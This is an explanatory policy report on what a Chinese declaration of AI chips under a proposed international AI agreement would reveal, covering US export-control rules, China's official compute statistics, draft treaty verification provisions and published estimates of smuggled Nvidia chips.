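# What a Chinese declaration of AI chips would reveal about export-control evasion

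## US chip controls and the idea of declaring compute

A compute declaration is a state's formal report, under an international agreement, of the AI chips it holds and sometimes of those it makes. Many proposed agreements on advanced AI would begin with one, since governments would struggle to cap or monitor a stock of chips without knowing its size. Declaring would be routine for most countries, but China has more to lose. The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since 2022, and some of the chips in Chinese data centres arrived in breach of those restrictions. An honest count could help American officials work out which ones. It could also show them how well China's own chip factories run and which foreign parts they still need. Beijing therefore has a reason to refuse or falsify a declaration that has little to do with its views on AI, though the strength of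 that reason is disputed.

### Why proposals count chips

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100 is the standard example, and Huawei's Ascend 910C is the best-known Chinese one. Both perform many multiplications and additions in parallel, which make up most of the work of running a neural network.

Chips are usually what gets counted because the other ingredients of AI are harder to track. Training data and algorithms are easy to copy, and people can take ideas with them when they leave. A chip is a physical object that draws hundreds of watts and needs a building with power and cooling, and only a handful of companies can make its parts. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), by Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes how narrow the supply chain is. Nvidia's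 H200 depends on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, for both its processor and its packaging. A single Korean company, SK Hynix, controls roughly 60 percent of the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that AI chips need. Egan and Sanders add that Chinese AI companies themselves name the shortage of chips as their critical bottleneck. A chip count still measures only capacity, not how it was used.

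Chips vary widely in computing power, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. They divide the number of operations a chip can do each second by the H100's figure at the same precision (the number of bits the chip uses for each number). An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice that on 8-bit numbers. A chip that does 800 trillion on 16-bit numbers and has no faster 8-bit mode would count as about 0.8 of an H100 on the 16-bit measure and about 0.4 on the 8-bit measure. Sources differ on which measure they use.

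US regulations use a related score, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies speed in trillions of operations a second by the bit length. The H100 scores about 15,800 (990 × 16). Nvidia's H20, a weakened model for the Chinese market, scores about 2,400, or 0.15 of an H100. Egan and Sanders mixed the methods, converting AMD's chips by 8-bit speed and Huawei's by TPP, and their figures imply that one Ascend 910C is worth about three quarters of an H200. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory and the same arithmetic speed, so their count in H200s is the same in H100s as long as the unit ignores memory. Ignoring memory is a real weakness of the unit, because the H20 has plenty of memory bandwidth and is much better at running finished models than 0.15 of an H100 would be.

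A national total in H100-equivalents would reveal little about smuggling, because it wouldn't show how many chips of each model China has. Because of the history of the controls, a list by model would be much more revealing.

### What Nvidia could lawfully sell to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes the export controls. It sets performance limits above which a chip needs a licence for China. Nvidia responded to the early limits by designing new models just beneath them, and BIS then moved the limits. Each model therefore had its own period of lawful sale:

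- Until 26 August 2022: the A100, with no licence needed. On that day, Nvidia disclosed, the US government told the company that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export the A100 and the newer H100 to China. On 7 October BIS released general controls on advanced computing chips, the ones it later revised in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). They caught both models.
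- Late 2022 to October 2023: the A800 and H800. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Nvidia made these by slowing the link between chips to 400 gigabytes a second. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. BIS closed the route in October 2023 with limits on TPP and on performance density (roughly, processing power per area of chip), which a slower link does nothing to reduce.
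- November 2023 to April 2025: the H20, which Nvidia announced once BIS had controlled the A800 and H800. In April 2025 Washington began to require a licence for the H20 too.
- From August 2025: the H20 again, under licence, on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds. Beijing then raised security concerns about the chip. Since January 2026 the H20 has come under the same licensing policy as the H200.
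- From 15 January 2026: the H200, under licence, with BIS deciding case by case.

Nvidia's newer flagship data-centre chips, the Blackwell generation, have never been lawful to export to mainland China, so any found there were almost certainly smuggled. An A100 there could be lawful or smuggled, depending on when it crossed the border.

The current policy on the H200 is set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export. Because the chips enter the country for testing, the government can also collect a 25 percent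 import tariff on them. Shipments of a chip model to China and Macau may not exceed half of the maker's shipments of that model to US customers. Egan and Sanders put this cap at 850,000 H200s, because Nvidia had sold about two million, perhaps 85 percent of them to US customers. They expected Chinese factories to produce the equivalent of about 390,000 H200s in 2026.

Sales were far below the ceiling. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce responsible for BIS, told Congress on 14 July that exports of the H200 to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent then received their first deliveries by August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put each company's US-licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside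 the mainland. Chips that Chinese buyers acquire under licence are therefore not always in China, which makes it harder to check a declaration against sales records.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products (the family that includes the H100 and H200) to China in the third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 a chip, that is about 80,000 chips, under a tenth of the ceiling. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, disclosed on an earnings call on 17 November that the shipments had since stopped.

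Sales required Beijing's approval as well as Washington's. CNAS noted reports in January that Chinese customs officials had told agents the H200 could not enter the country, and that the authorities had told technology companies to buy it only when necessary. By November Beijing had been refusing most deliveries, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise attributed this to a preference for building demand for Chinese chips. As of early December 2026, the US licensing policy is still in place, but Nvidia is not using it.

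### Chinese companies abroad and the rule of November 2026

A Chinese company can also keep its chips outside China or rent someone else's, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) spent much of 2026 on these two possibilities. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (BIS, 2026), dated 31 May, dealt with the first. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the data centre is in another country. This requirement dates from 17 November 2023, but BIS later folded it into the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. When the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that scheme, exporters began to ask whether the older requirement still applied, which it did.

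US export controls did not cover rented compute until 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant volume of compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another state under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means an aggregate TPP above 12,000,000, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, a small cluster by the standards of companies training leading models. An operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading the work over several linked sites. Data centres already supplying such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get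 a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems of the kind that online shops and social media companies run.

The same rule adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers diversion likely. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on 17 November, before the rule took effect (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026).

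It is unclear whether the earlier renting was lawful. BIS makes several assertions in the rule about the legal status of past deployments, but lawyers at Morrison Foerster call these assertions "contestable".

### Where Chinese compute comes from

All this leaves Chinese developers with four sources of compute: lawful imports, smuggled chips, domestic chips and remote compute.

Lawful imports are the chips that Nvidia, AMD and others sold to China while the rules allowed it. They include chips that Chinese companies stockpiled before a control took effect. Stockpiling was not especially difficult. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS takes time to draft controls, which can give buyers advance warning, and that antitrust terms Beijing set in 2020 require Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors.

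A smuggled chip is one that entered China in breach of the export controls in force at the time. It may be the same model as a chip that entered lawfully. Nobody outside China has counted smuggled chips directly, and estimates of their number vary widely.

Even a declaration of domestic chips, above all Huawei's Ascend series, could reveal evasion of US controls and expose foreign suppliers. According to Egan and Sanders, researchers discovered in late 2024 that Huawei had probably used another company, Sophgo, as a front to obtain nearly three million TSMC-made chips for its Ascend 910B processor. BIS concluded in May 2025 that Huawei had developed the Ascend chips in violation of US controls.

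Remote compute means chips outside China that Chinese firms use over the internet. It is easy to confuse with smuggling when the evidence is a finished model. Technopolis News reported that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, though the article gives no measurements, so the claim deserves some caution. The export lawyer Dan Fisher-Owens thinks the training may have happened in data centres abroad. If an agreement had each state report the chips on its own soil, this compute would appear in the declarations of countries such as Malaysia rather than in China's.

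### The problem for Beijing

A declaration would require China to tell the United States, which controls its supply, what compute it has and, by implication, how it got it. China also has much less compute than the United States. Egan and Sanders cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put 74.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in the United States in early 2025 and 11.5 percent in countries other than these two, which leaves about 14 percent for China. American officials could use the declaration to cut off whatever supply routes still worked. The United States would presumably file a declaration too, but it has no smuggled Nvidia chips to hide. China does have some leverage. In July 2025 BIS dropped its licence requirements for chip-design software after Beijing agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms. Such leverage might help China bargain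 for protection, but it would not make the information less useful to the United States.

### US-China talks after the 2026 summits

Diplomacy has not yet addressed this problem. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, due to meet again in November, and agreed to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, except that the White House uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese State Council uses "AI". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, there were no major breakthroughs, although analysts saw some value in the working groups.

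Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the remote-access rule took effect. They agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and to maintain a trade truce that expires in January, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said that they had discussed superintelligence and that both sides were strongly interested, but he did not define the term. No agreement between the two countries yet requires either to declare its AI chips.

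## What China already reports and what draft agreements would add

Several times a year, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) announces the country's total "intelligent computing power", meaning the combined speed of its AI hardware. This total is the least revealing part of a compute declaration. Draft agreements on AI would require much more detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have each state list the location, model and serial number of nearly every AI chip on its territory within 120 days. Tax invoices and purchasing records reveal more than the national total and less than such a list, and they have already exposed some restricted chips without any agreement.

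### The official total

The ministry measures computing power in exaflops. One exaflop is a billion billion arithmetic operations a second. Zhang Yunming, a vice minister, gave the total for 2025 as 1,590 exaflops at a press conference on 21 January 2026, according to Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026). The National Data Administration, a separate agency, gave the same figure in its annual report, which CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) summarises. In April Zhang announced a total of 1,882 exaflops for the end of March, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026).

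Converting these figures into H100-equivalents requires knowing their precision. The clearest statement of it is in a news report carried by the National Bureau of Statistics (2026), which labels the total for the end of June 2026, 2,185 exaflops, as 16-bit and gives growth over the year as 177 percent. Dividing 2,185 by 2.77 gives 789 exaflops for June 2025, almost exactly the 788 that another vice minister announced at the time, according to Henan Provincial Government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025). So the ministry was probably using 16-bit figures throughout that year, including for the total of 1,590.

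Earlier figures don't fit the series. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), citing the ministry, put AI computing power at 90 exaflops at the end of 2024. The ministry's figure six months later was nearly nine times as high. No country adds chips that fast, so the ministry almost certainly changed its method, perhaps by switching from 32-bit to 16-bit operations. Differences in coverage can also confuse readers. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index*, by the ministry's think tank, gave an early total of 135 exaflops for computing of all kinds. It left out Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, and its estimate of general-purpose computing covered servers but not personal computers or phones. The parties to an agreement would have to agree on what to count before anyone filed a number.

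If the total is at 16-bit precision, the conversion is simple. Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

1,590 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.61 million H100-equivalents

At 8-bit precision, the same 1,590 exaflops would equal only about 0.8 million. The 16-bit series follows. Its latest total comes from 周 and 赵 (2026), *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*, and its 2030 target comes from China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026).

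| Date | Official total (exaflops) | H100-equivalents at 16-bit precision |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.90 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.62 million |
| 2030 (target) | 9,800 | 9.91 million |

Chips from very different sources could add up to the same total. A stock of 1,590 exaflops could be 1.6 million H100s, nearly all of them smuggled, about 2.1 million Huawei Ascend 910Cs, or 10.7 million H20s that Nvidia sold lawfully. The real stock is a mixture of these and many other chips, and many different mixtures would give the same total. An analyst could estimate the number of smuggled chips by subtracting estimates of Huawei's output and Nvidia's lawful sales, but a ten percent error in the official total would shift the result by 160,000 H100-equivalents, and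 nobody outside the ministry knows whether the total is even that accurate.

Officials have published a few finer details. At the end of June, China had 52 AI computing facilities with more than 10,000 accelerator cards each, according to CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power* (2026), which doesn't identify the sites or their chips. Some cities publish their own totals. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, has more than 125 exaflops of computing power, 96 percent of it for AI, according to 廉 (2026). The AI portion is equivalent to about 121,000 H100s, but the source doesn't indicate who made the chips.

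China's official total of 1,882 exaflops is far higher than the computing power of the Chinese machines on the Top500 list of supercomputers, but the gap is poor evidence of concealment, let alone of smuggling. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) makes this comparison and reports that some experts suspect a "dark pool" of compute. The gap comes mostly from how the list is compiled. Top500 ranks machines on 64-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 is about 15 times slower than at 16-bit. Owners also enter their machines voluntarily, and operators of commercial AI data centres in any country seldom do.

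### Invoices and purchasing records

Ordinary Chinese paperwork has revealed more than the statistics. *China AI Firm Discloses $92 Million of Banned Nvidia Chip Servers* (Lin and Hawkins, 2026), published by Bloomberg on 10 April 2026, reported on Sharetronic Data Technology, a company that sells and rents out AI servers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*, the evidence was a set of invoices in the records of the State Taxation Administration, which showed Sharetronic selling 276 Supermicro servers and 32 Dell servers to a subsidiary in Shenzhen. The words "to Beijing" at the end of the full Bloomberg headline refer to the tax authority, to which Sharetronic had reported the sale, as Chinese companies routinely do. Sharetronic had not made a declaration to the ministry that counts computing power, or to anyone abroad.

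The invoices identified the servers but not the chips inside them, and it is unclear how Sharetronic obtained the servers. Every chip they could have contained was under US export controls at the time. The 308 servers cost about $300,000 each. The Supermicro model holds eight Nvidia chips, and if the Dell servers did too, the total was about 2,500 chips. That many H100s would be about 0.15 percent of the national total for 2025, far too few for anyone to notice.

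Public documents also show that four Chinese universities bought Supermicro servers with restricted Nvidia chips in 2025 and 2026, according to Reuters findings reported in 3DTested's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers*. Two of the four are known for military research, and one of those two, the Harbin Institute of Technology, works on missiles and satellites.

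A complete declaration would give Washington fuller evidence than the few hundred servers that happened to turn up in cases like these. The cases do offer some support for the argument that the danger of a declaration is overstated, because it would mostly confirm what Washington can find out anyway. American investigators can read the same documents as journalists, and Epoch AI already cites Bloomberg's investigative reporting as evidence that cloud companies divert chips. But the records cover only buyers who documented their purchases where outsiders could look, and nobody knows what share of the smuggled chips that is. Beijing could also close the databases.

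### The contents of the draft agreements

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Their draft treaty of November 2025 would cap the size of AI training runs, and it relies on chip tracking to enforce the cap.

Article V covers any group of chips with more speed or more memory than 16 H100s. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building are enough. Fourteen H20s also qualify because they have more memory than 16 H100s, although their combined speed is only about that of two H100s. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each party must file a register with a new Coalition Technical Body, and must then update it at least every 90 days. The register gives the location, type and quantity of the chips, the links between them, and serial numbers or other unique identifiers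 where available. Moving chips requires two weeks' notice and the body's approval, and a broken chip counts as working until the body has certified its destruction.

Article V does not require a party to report who sold a chip or when it crossed the border, but serial numbers could reveal much of that. In Appendix D, which deals with finding existing chips, Scher and colleagues propose gathering several years of sales records from chip makers such as Nvidia and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. If those companies recorded serial numbers by customer, an official with both the sales records and the declared serial numbers could look up the first buyer of a chip in a Chinese data centre. That buyer would often be a distributor or shell company in a third country, and a smuggling investigation would start there. The appendix also recommends monitoring the black market,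 including chip repair shops and smuggling networks, to stop states from supplying secret AI projects through unofficial channels. The same information would be just as useful to a prosecutor.

Under Article VI, the technical body would track new chips from the fabrication of processors and high-bandwidth memory through testing, packaging and assembly, and any plant it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Monitors would probably learn the yields of Chinese factories and which foreign parts and tools the factories use. The article also makes every sale of chipmaking equipment, even between two parties to the treaty, subject to a consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. China would therefore be revealing its factories' weak points to the United States, which could veto sales of the equipment that could fix them.

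The provision Beijing would find hardest to accept is probably in Article X, which requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, including declarations, registers and inspection results, unfiltered to the American and Chinese governments. The body must do this even though the same article tells it to take precautions to protect commercial and state secrets. The reasoning is that neither government would trust an international body to check the other, so each needs the raw data for its own analysis. That is sensible for verification, but nothing in Article X prevents the US government from sharing the register with the officials who enforce export controls.

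Article X also weakens the main alternative to declarations, surprise inspections of suspected sites, by requiring a consensus of the Executive Council. China could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. American officials would then have only the declaration and their own intelligence, which gives them more reason to demand a detailed declaration.

Scher and colleagues expect these measures to be introduced gradually, and Appendix C sketches a path they present as hypothetical. Limited declarations about hardware come first, followed by confidential annual exchanges covering the location and capacity of data centres. Negotiations on the full set of chip measures begin only in the third stage. Even after the treaty takes effect, the timetable in Appendix D moves from the largest clusters to the smallest. It covers those above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day and those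 between 16 and 100 over two years. This seems inconsistent with Article V, which sets a 120-day deadline for all clusters.

Other proposals are broadly similar. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the technical measures in eight of them. Seven include a registry of chip locations, six include tracking of chip production, and three include factory inspections. The July 2025 report by Ben Harack and colleagues includes all three measures. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper from the same month, includes the registry and production tracking but not factory inspections.

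Baker and colleagues explain why verifiers want this information. They divide the work into checking that declared uses of compute comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. For the second task, verifiers must account for the use of every known data centre and rule out hidden ones, and they can do neither without some idea of how many chips exist. Baker and colleagues also take care to protect confidential information, but by this they chiefly mean AI models, data and code. The procedures they describe could keep a Chinese company's model secret while exposing the smuggled chips that run it.

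They do mention a possible benefit that would matter to Beijing. If the United States could verify how exported chips were being used, it might no longer need to ban sales to whole countries. A declaration could then be a step towards buying chips lawfully, which would make past smuggling less important to both sides. This depends on Washington caring mainly about how China uses the chips rather than how many it has, but the controls so far suggest that it cares about both.

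Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory assess only technical feasibility. They explicitly leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions, which are where China's difficulty lies. They expect most existing chips to come under control because states declare them when they join. New chips are comparatively easy to track because so few factories can make them. Hidden existing chips are the hardest to find, because satellites reliably detect data centres only above about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100-equivalents. A purchase the size of Sharetronic's, roughly a quarter of that, could fall below the limit. An agreement would therefore rely most on China's honesty when it joins, which is also when it would have the most past smuggling to reveal.

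### Five levels of disclosure

These proposed declarations vary in how much they would reveal. In the table, each level includes the information in the levels above it, except that a state could report its factories' output separately.

| Level of detail | What it would disclose | Which verification task needs it | What China publishes now |
|---|---|---|---|
| National total | Overall computing capacity, with nothing about origin | Comparing countries, or setting a national cap | Yes, several times a year |
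| Count by model | How many foreign chips exceed recorded lawful sales, and how far China relies on its own chips | Converting different chips to a common unit; comparing declarations with sales records | No |
| Count by site | Which companies, universities or military bodies hold the foreign chips | Inspections; checks against satellite images and electricity use | Fragments, such as the number of very large sites and some city totals |
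| Serial numbers | The first recorded buyer of each chip, and so perhaps the smuggling route | Detecting chips that a state has counted twice, swapped or removed | No |
| Production records | Factory output, yields, and dependence on foreign parts and equipment | Making sure that every new chip enters the register | No |

The largest step for China is probably moving from the national total to a count by model. An American official could then subtract the recorded lawful sales of each foreign model from the number declared. The unexplained remainder would show roughly how many chips had been smuggled, but not who had smuggled them. For a model that Nvidia was never allowed to sell in China, the remainder would be the whole declared number.

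Site-level counts would identify who owns the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch could trace another 1.12 million only to China, not to specific owners, and a register would fill that gap. It would add less about the largest data centres, because intelligence agencies probably already know where those are, according to Scher and colleagues, though knowing a data centre's location doesn't reveal which chips are inside.

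An agreement might not need the manufacturers' serial numbers. Inspectors could follow a chip from now on by attaching a new tag, without knowing the chip's past, and Article V's wording on other unique identifiers seems to allow this. But new tags would not help them judge whether the first declaration was complete. The obvious way to check that is to compare the declared chips with the makers' sales records and ask where the missing ones went. An export-control investigator would make the same comparison. Confidentiality schemes and amnesties try to separate the two uses, because the same data would serve both.

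How much detail a declaration needs also depends on the rule it supports. A cap on national capacity could in principle require only a single number, if the other side believed it. Scher and colleagues want to stop training runs above a fixed size, so they need to know which chips are connected to each other. That requires the more detailed kinds of declaration towards the bottom of the table.

### What Chinese companies tell Beijing

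All the drafts assume that a government can find out which chips are on its territory, but Beijing may not fully know. MIIT announced in September 2026 that it had achieved integrated monitoring of computing power nationwide, according to China Daily. Officials said the purpose was mainly to match spare capacity with customers, for which a cluster's speed matters more than its origin. Coverage may also be incomplete. An anonymous web post, *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS*, attributes to the National Data Administration a figure of 1.45 million petaflops connected to the national monitoring platform in July, out of 2.45 million (2,450 exaflops), which would leave about 40 percent outside it. The source is weak and its total is somewhat higher than MIIT's figures from around that time would suggest, so the share is at best a rough indication.

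Companies also have reasons to keep foreign chips off official forms. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the Chinese authorities had told data-centre projects with state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel their orders. An operator that kept its Nvidia chips despite such an order would be admitting disobedience if it declared them. Declaring foreign chips would be especially awkward for state-owned companies such as China Mobile, which has contracted more than 7 gigawatts of AI data centres and has publicly promised to innovate with domestic technology from chips to models. Private companies that spend only their own money are freer to use foreign chips. But if smugglers brought the chips in without declaring them to Chinese customs, the import broke both Chinese and American law, and the owner might prefer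 to avoid questions about it.

Local governments have the opposite motive, to report as much capacity as possible. Hohhot promotes itself as a future world capital of computing and spends 128 million yuan a year on the industry, including on vouchers for computing services. Officials there would gain nothing by leaving out a cluster that uses American chips. A national total in exaflops suits everyone because local governments can count the capacity without anyone recording the chip models. They could no longer do so if Beijing asked for models and serial numbers.

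Parts of the Chinese state hold more detailed records than the published statistics, such as the State Taxation Administration's invoices. To prepare an honest declaration, Beijing could combine tax, customs and electricity records with its own inspections. It would then be investigating its own companies under an agreement that sends the results to Washington. A company that answers a ministry survey today can expect the answer to stay in China. Under Article X, the same answer could reach the US government within four months and expose the company, its suppliers and its foreign subsidiaries to sanctions. Companies would therefore probably hide more from Beijing after an agreement than they do now.

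China's declaration could therefore be false even if its leaders wanted it to be true. Scher and colleagues distinguish clusters that a government has overlooked from clusters it has concealed, and regard concealment as the more serious problem. But if American intelligence found 3,000 undeclared H100s in a Shenzhen warehouse, it would struggle to tell whether the government had hidden them or the owner had lied to the government.

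### Chinese secrecy and data law

Chinese law restricts what companies and individuals may tell foreigners. Under Article 36 of the Data Security Law of 2021, no organisation or person in China may give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without official approval. Fines reach five million yuan in serious cases. The State Secrets Law covers secrets in economic development, science and technology as well as defence. Its 2024 revision also requires officials to protect "work secrets", meaning internal information that is not formally classified but could do harm if it leaked. A 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law extended the definition of spying to cover any documents and data relating to national security and interests. An inventory of AI chips that includes their addresses could plausibly fall under all of these laws.

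None of this would stop the Chinese government from making a declaration. It can approve a transfer or declassify its own information, and Article 36 provides for the authorities to handle foreign requests under treaties China has joined. Governments have also agreed to exchange secrets before. Scher and colleagues mention that, as part of the START I treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other site diagrams and coordinates for their strategic weapons under a classified agreement.

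China's security laws are a greater obstacle to checking the declaration. Baker and colleagues list whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among the methods states could use soonest, because neither needs new technology. Staff are also the people best able to correct a false declaration, but a Chinese technician who told an American inspector about an undeclared cluster could face prosecution unless Beijing had authorised the conversation. Article X of the draft by Scher and colleagues would bar states from prosecuting such people, void any contract that required their silence and oblige other parties to offer them asylum. To comply, China would have to write exceptions into several of its security laws.

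## Estimates of smuggled and stockpiled foreign chips

Outsiders cannot count the Nvidia chips in China's data centres, so researchers use court cases, news reports and online advertisements to estimate how many were smuggled. The most detailed public estimate, in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, or roughly a third of China's computing power, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An honest declaration would replace that range with a single number. How much Washington would gain depends on why the range is so wide and on whether American officials already know more than the researchers.

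### Chips that went missing abroad

Epoch AI made two estimates, one from each end of the smuggling route, and then combined them. The first starts from a database of twelve cases in 2024 and 2025 in which chips were reportedly diverted from the legitimate supply chain to China. Most of the cases come from American indictments and investigative journalism, and Epoch left out attempts that it knew had failed. They total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The H100-equivalent figure is higher because many of the chips were B200s, a Blackwell model with about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100.

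Two cases account for nearly nine tenths of the total. One is the alleged diversion of $2.5 billion worth of servers made by the American company Supermicro (141,000 H100-equivalents). The other is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore (111,000). Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but an Nvidia audit found only about 86,000 of them.

Some allegations may be false, and some diverted chips may never have reached China, so Epoch discounted the total. It assumed that between half and all of the Supermicro servers arrived, and that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips did. It then cut the total by roughly another fifth to allow for errors in the reporting.

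The most important step is the next one, in which Epoch divided the discounted total by a detection rate, the share of diverted compute that has been discovered, because investigators and journalists catch only some smugglers. It assumed a median of 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent, though a note to the same report puts the top of the range at 60. Epoch chose these numbers by analogy with tax evasion, which has a detection rate of about 25 percent, and corporate fraud, at about 33 percent, rather than from data on chip smuggling. It argued that the rate for chips should be higher than for some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes the earlier deals.

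A calculation with middle values shows how this works. Three quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all the chips in the smaller cases make about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Then:

190,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

Epoch ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats such a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs, and got a median of about 530,000. The simple calculation gives 1.5 million if the detection rate is 10 percent and 190,000 if it is 80 percent. These results nearly match the ends of Epoch's interval for this half of the model, which runs from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the assumed detection rate, which nobody can measure without knowing how many chips smugglers moved.

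Leaving out Megaspeed would lower the simple calculation to about 430,000, and counting all 50,000 missing chips would raise it to 790,000. The case has become less clear since Epoch published. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia later visited more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips. But two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia had told US officials it visited said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

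### Sellers inside China

Smugglers also need buyers. Selling smuggled chips is not illegal in China, so many vendors advertise, and journalists can find these vendors. *The Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and made direct contact with 25. *The New York Times* found nearly 100 shops a month later and spoke to 11.

Epoch's second estimate multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, it assumed 38 to 150 vendors. For 2025, when fewer reporters were counting vendors, it widened the range to 20 to 200. A vendor might sell from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Epoch raised the upper limit on sales per vendor for April to July 2025, when the United States had blocked H20 exports to China, because the *Financial Times* had reported that one trader alone sold almost $400 million worth of chips in that period. Finally,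 Epoch scaled up the result because it assumed that only about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through vendors whom reporters could find, and that the rest go straight to companies that arrange their own imports.

The median estimate from this side is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The geometric midpoints of the 2024 ranges, about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips each, give only 120,000 chips for the year. The upper bound is high because the reporting can't rule out a handful of very large sellers, which could multiply that total.

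Epoch combined the two estimates by averaging pairs of simulated results, with more weight on the diversion cases. Averaging narrows the range because a combined result is very low only if both estimates come out low together, so the combined lower bound of 290,000 is above the lower bound of either estimate. This is reasonable if the two estimates have independent errors. If one of them is simply wrong, it would be better to treat them as rival answers, which would give an interval from about 200,000 to around two million. The 290,000 is therefore not a firm minimum.

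### How independent the three estimates are

Two other groups have published estimates that look close to Epoch's. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a CNAS working paper by Grunewald and Fist (2025), estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Aqib Zakaria, estimates a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents.

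Grunewald and Fist modelled two smuggling routes. In one, many small vendors use shell companies to buy from resellers abroad. In the other, one to ten real cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia each order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and send 40 to 99 percent of them on to China. They were 95 percent sure that smugglers used the small-vendor route but gave only a 20 percent chance that the cloud route was also in use. The Megaspeed allegations, if true, would be an example of the cloud route.

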